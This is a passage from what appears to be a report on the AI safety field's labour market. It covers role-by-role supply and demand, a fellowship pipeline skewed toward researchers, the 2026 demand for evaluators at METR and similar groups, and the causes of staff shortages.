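This is good evidence that many people in the field think its workforce is out of balance, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the organizers invited people from a fairly narrow set of institutions. Because the question asked about extra resources, a low ranking also doesn't mean that respondents thought technical research was unimportant.

### Supply and need by role

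The table's supply figures come from adding up organizations in the 2025 headcount, which put each organization under a single subject. Its percentages are the share of Zurek's vacancies with each skill.

| Work | Known supply | Signs of need | Who seems scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Most of about 600 technical staff | 43% of vacancies, including other research | Senior researchers who can mentor |
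| Evaluation | About 100 at METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute | Audit bills; METR wants to be several times larger | Experienced evaluators |
| Security | About 20 at specialist groups; company staff uncounted | 19% of vacancies | Security experts who know AI |
| Policy and law | About 220 at governance bodies | Policy 24%, law 1% | People with government experience |
| Social science | No count | No category on the job board | Unknown |
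| Operations | No count | 15–19% of vacancies | Chiefs of staff and heads of operations |
| Founding and managing | No count | 349 leadership vacancies | Managers; little evidence on founders |
| Public communication | About 80 at advocacy groups | 7% of vacancies, 21% at nonprofits | People who can reach a general audience |

Social science is the clearest example of a need that employers can overlook and job listings can fail to reflect. At the February meeting, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more work on the danger that a few people could use AI to seize power. This is largely a question about coups, courts, armies and elections, which political scientists and historians have long studied. Many of them may already be doing useful research without being included in the headcount. AI safety organizations hire mostly through the field's own fellowships, so they are unlikely to know about this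 research.

The 1% for law is also easy to misread. Nearly half of the 44 vacancies that called for legal skills also called for both policy and research skills, so employers seem to want lawyers who can do more than legal work. If audit laws pass, companies and auditors will both need people to interpret them, and past vacancies don't reflect that demand.

### A pipeline built for researchers

Many people who run training programs think AI safety trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. A 2025 review found more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to do research. Each of those three accepted at most 2% of applicants. Someone who would be an average researcher but an excellent campaigner therefore had few ways to gain experience, and could easily conclude that the field had no use for them.

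Critics of this arrangement also argue that it affects who gets jobs outside research. A fellowship shows that someone cares about AI risk and knows the field. An applicant for a management job who started as a researcher will have that evidence, but a manager from a technology company may not, despite having far more relevant experience.

An experienced hiring manager replied that, given only that information, the former researcher would still be the better choice, because a researcher can learn to be an adequate manager, but a manager without a technical background may never learn enough to set a research team's priorities. A former civil servant agreed, and said they had taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organization, but every student had dropped out. The critic who had made the argument said the hiring manager had persuaded them.

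The reply is convincing for people who lead research teams but much less so for heads of finance, operations or communications. Zurek found that only 8.6% of leadership vacancies listed research as a main skill, while 52% listed management and 34% policy. Some jobs not tagged for research may still require technical knowledge, because the job board tags only the most important skills.

The number of research fellows is also high for the number of jobs. According to a spring 2026 estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. If the field grew at the rates in the 2025 headcount, it would add fewer than 300 jobs, so there would be at least seven fellows for every new job. The true ratio is lower, because some people do two fellowships, some return to university and some existing jobs open up. But even at three to one, many trained people would be looking for work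 while employers complained of a shortage.

Some organizations have begun to respond. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) described operations and management jobs as very useful but neglected. By November 2026, Larkin could list a fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals and an intensive program in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Both came out of the Generator Residency, a program for people who want to build up the field.

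Acelas (2025) took a much more positive view in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* and wanted other causes to copy AI safety's success at recruiting. The two views are compatible, because the field has been very good at attracting young researchers and the complaint is that it hasn't been as good at attracting other people.

### Evaluators in 2026

Demand for evaluators changed quickly in 2026. METR had only 35 staff in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider interview. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to become several times larger but couldn't find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000. A month later, METR was offering as much as $578,583 for an expert in investigating cyberattacks, according to Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026), which mocks the advertisement.

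In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If METR was still the same size, about a sixth of its staff were working inside one company. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give them the same access as employees. The four organizations, which also have their own research to do, had 94 technical staff between them in the 2025 headcount.

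Laws could require far more auditors. Illinois passed an audit requirement in July 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of the largest companies' safety practices. Two other members of Congress told Transformer that they were writing a bill to have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors. That seems sensible, but the government would have to recruit from the same small group as the independent auditors. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions that audits raise.

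A shortage of AI safety workers also makes it harder to find people independent enough to oversee AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company to oversee it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Strict independence rules like those for accountants might disqualify several of the people best able to do the work.

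More staff wouldn't solve every problem in AI testing. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers complained of getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release, often through a connection shared with other testers that limited how much they could use it. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan attributed this to companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. Ten new evaluators with the same limited access might spend most of their time waiting to use the models, whereas a law that guaranteed access would help existing evaluators do more.

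### Beginners and AI research assistants

AI is also changing which researchers employers want. Some teams at frontier companies told Teichman that their way of working had changed completely in three years, and that AI agents could now build whole features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly. Junior engineers often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite.

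The organizations Teichman interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for routine technical work and more people who can choose research directions, check what AI produces and deal with other people. Most of the technical organizations thought Connectors would become more valuable, though they still mainly wanted Iterators.

This makes the shortage of mentors harder to fix, because people become senior by working in junior jobs first. An organization that gives its beginners' work to AI saves supervision time this year but will have nobody to promote in five years. Employers who expect AGI by 2030 may not care about that, but those who expect it in 2040 should probably keep hiring some beginners even when an AI agent would be cheaper.

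### Where the shortages come from

The shortage of senior researchers probably results mostly from the field's youth and from competition for experienced staff. Most of the field's growth has come since 2020, so few people have had ten years to become experts. Ordinary AI employers, which don't depend on 80,000 Hours for recruits, have the same problem. Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025*, a study for the British government, found that 35% of organizations struggled to fill AI jobs and that senior posts were particularly difficult to fill. Career advice may have made the problem slightly worse in AI safety by encouraging people to enter directly instead of gaining experience elsewhere first.

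The shortage of operations staff and managers is easier to connect with the pipeline, which mostly trains researchers. But advertisements for generalist jobs reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, and employers reject nearly all of them. That suggests many people have heard that the field needs them. They lack experience in AI safety, or a way to prove that their other experience is relevant. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes the difficulty of matching skilled people to jobs as a failure of the market, not of the candidates.

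Advisers can reinforce this by repeating what employers recommend. When 80,000 Hours asked the 38 leaders how people could prepare for jobs, the programs they mentioned most often included BlueDot's courses, MATS and the ERA fellowship (*Survey results*, 2025). Employers recommend the programs they already hire from, so repeating their advice brings more applicants through the same programs. The advice is useful for an individual, but it does little to bring in people with different backgrounds.

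A lack of money causes some staff shortages, even though leaders often say that people are scarcer than funds. Beth Barnes can say this because donors want to support METR. Someone who failed to get a grant for a new organization has no vacancies to advertise and probably won't appear in a survey of employers. Only about 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, and some say they miss good opportunities because they lack time to assess them. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the philanthropic money and doesn't fund some kinds of project, so those projects may go without staff no matter how many people want to do the work.

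Government jobs have restrictions that career advice can't remove. Some require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and most policy work has to be done in a capital city. The leaders Conor Barnes surveyed had trouble finding European citizens who understood AI, as well as people who spoke Mandarin. Visa rules may also keep foreign researchers out of jobs in the United States and Britain, but there is little evidence on how often this happens in AI safety. In the British government's survey, 38% of businesses had recruited from abroad, so foreign hiring matters to AI employers in general.

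Pay and company hiring probably matter most for evaluation, security and teaching. METR's salaries are higher than the $325,000 maximum that InternetUA gives for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, but OpenAI can also offer shares. Universities and governments can rarely match either. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that companies were drawing professors and students away from universities and that society could lose the expertise to govern what they build. A professor who leaves for an AI company is no longer available to train future evaluators or to become one. One participant in the February survey thought that most safety fellowships act as internship programs for the companies, and considered this fine but wanted the field to do more. Advisers and fellowships choose which employers to promote to the people they have trained, although they can't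 set the companies' salaries.
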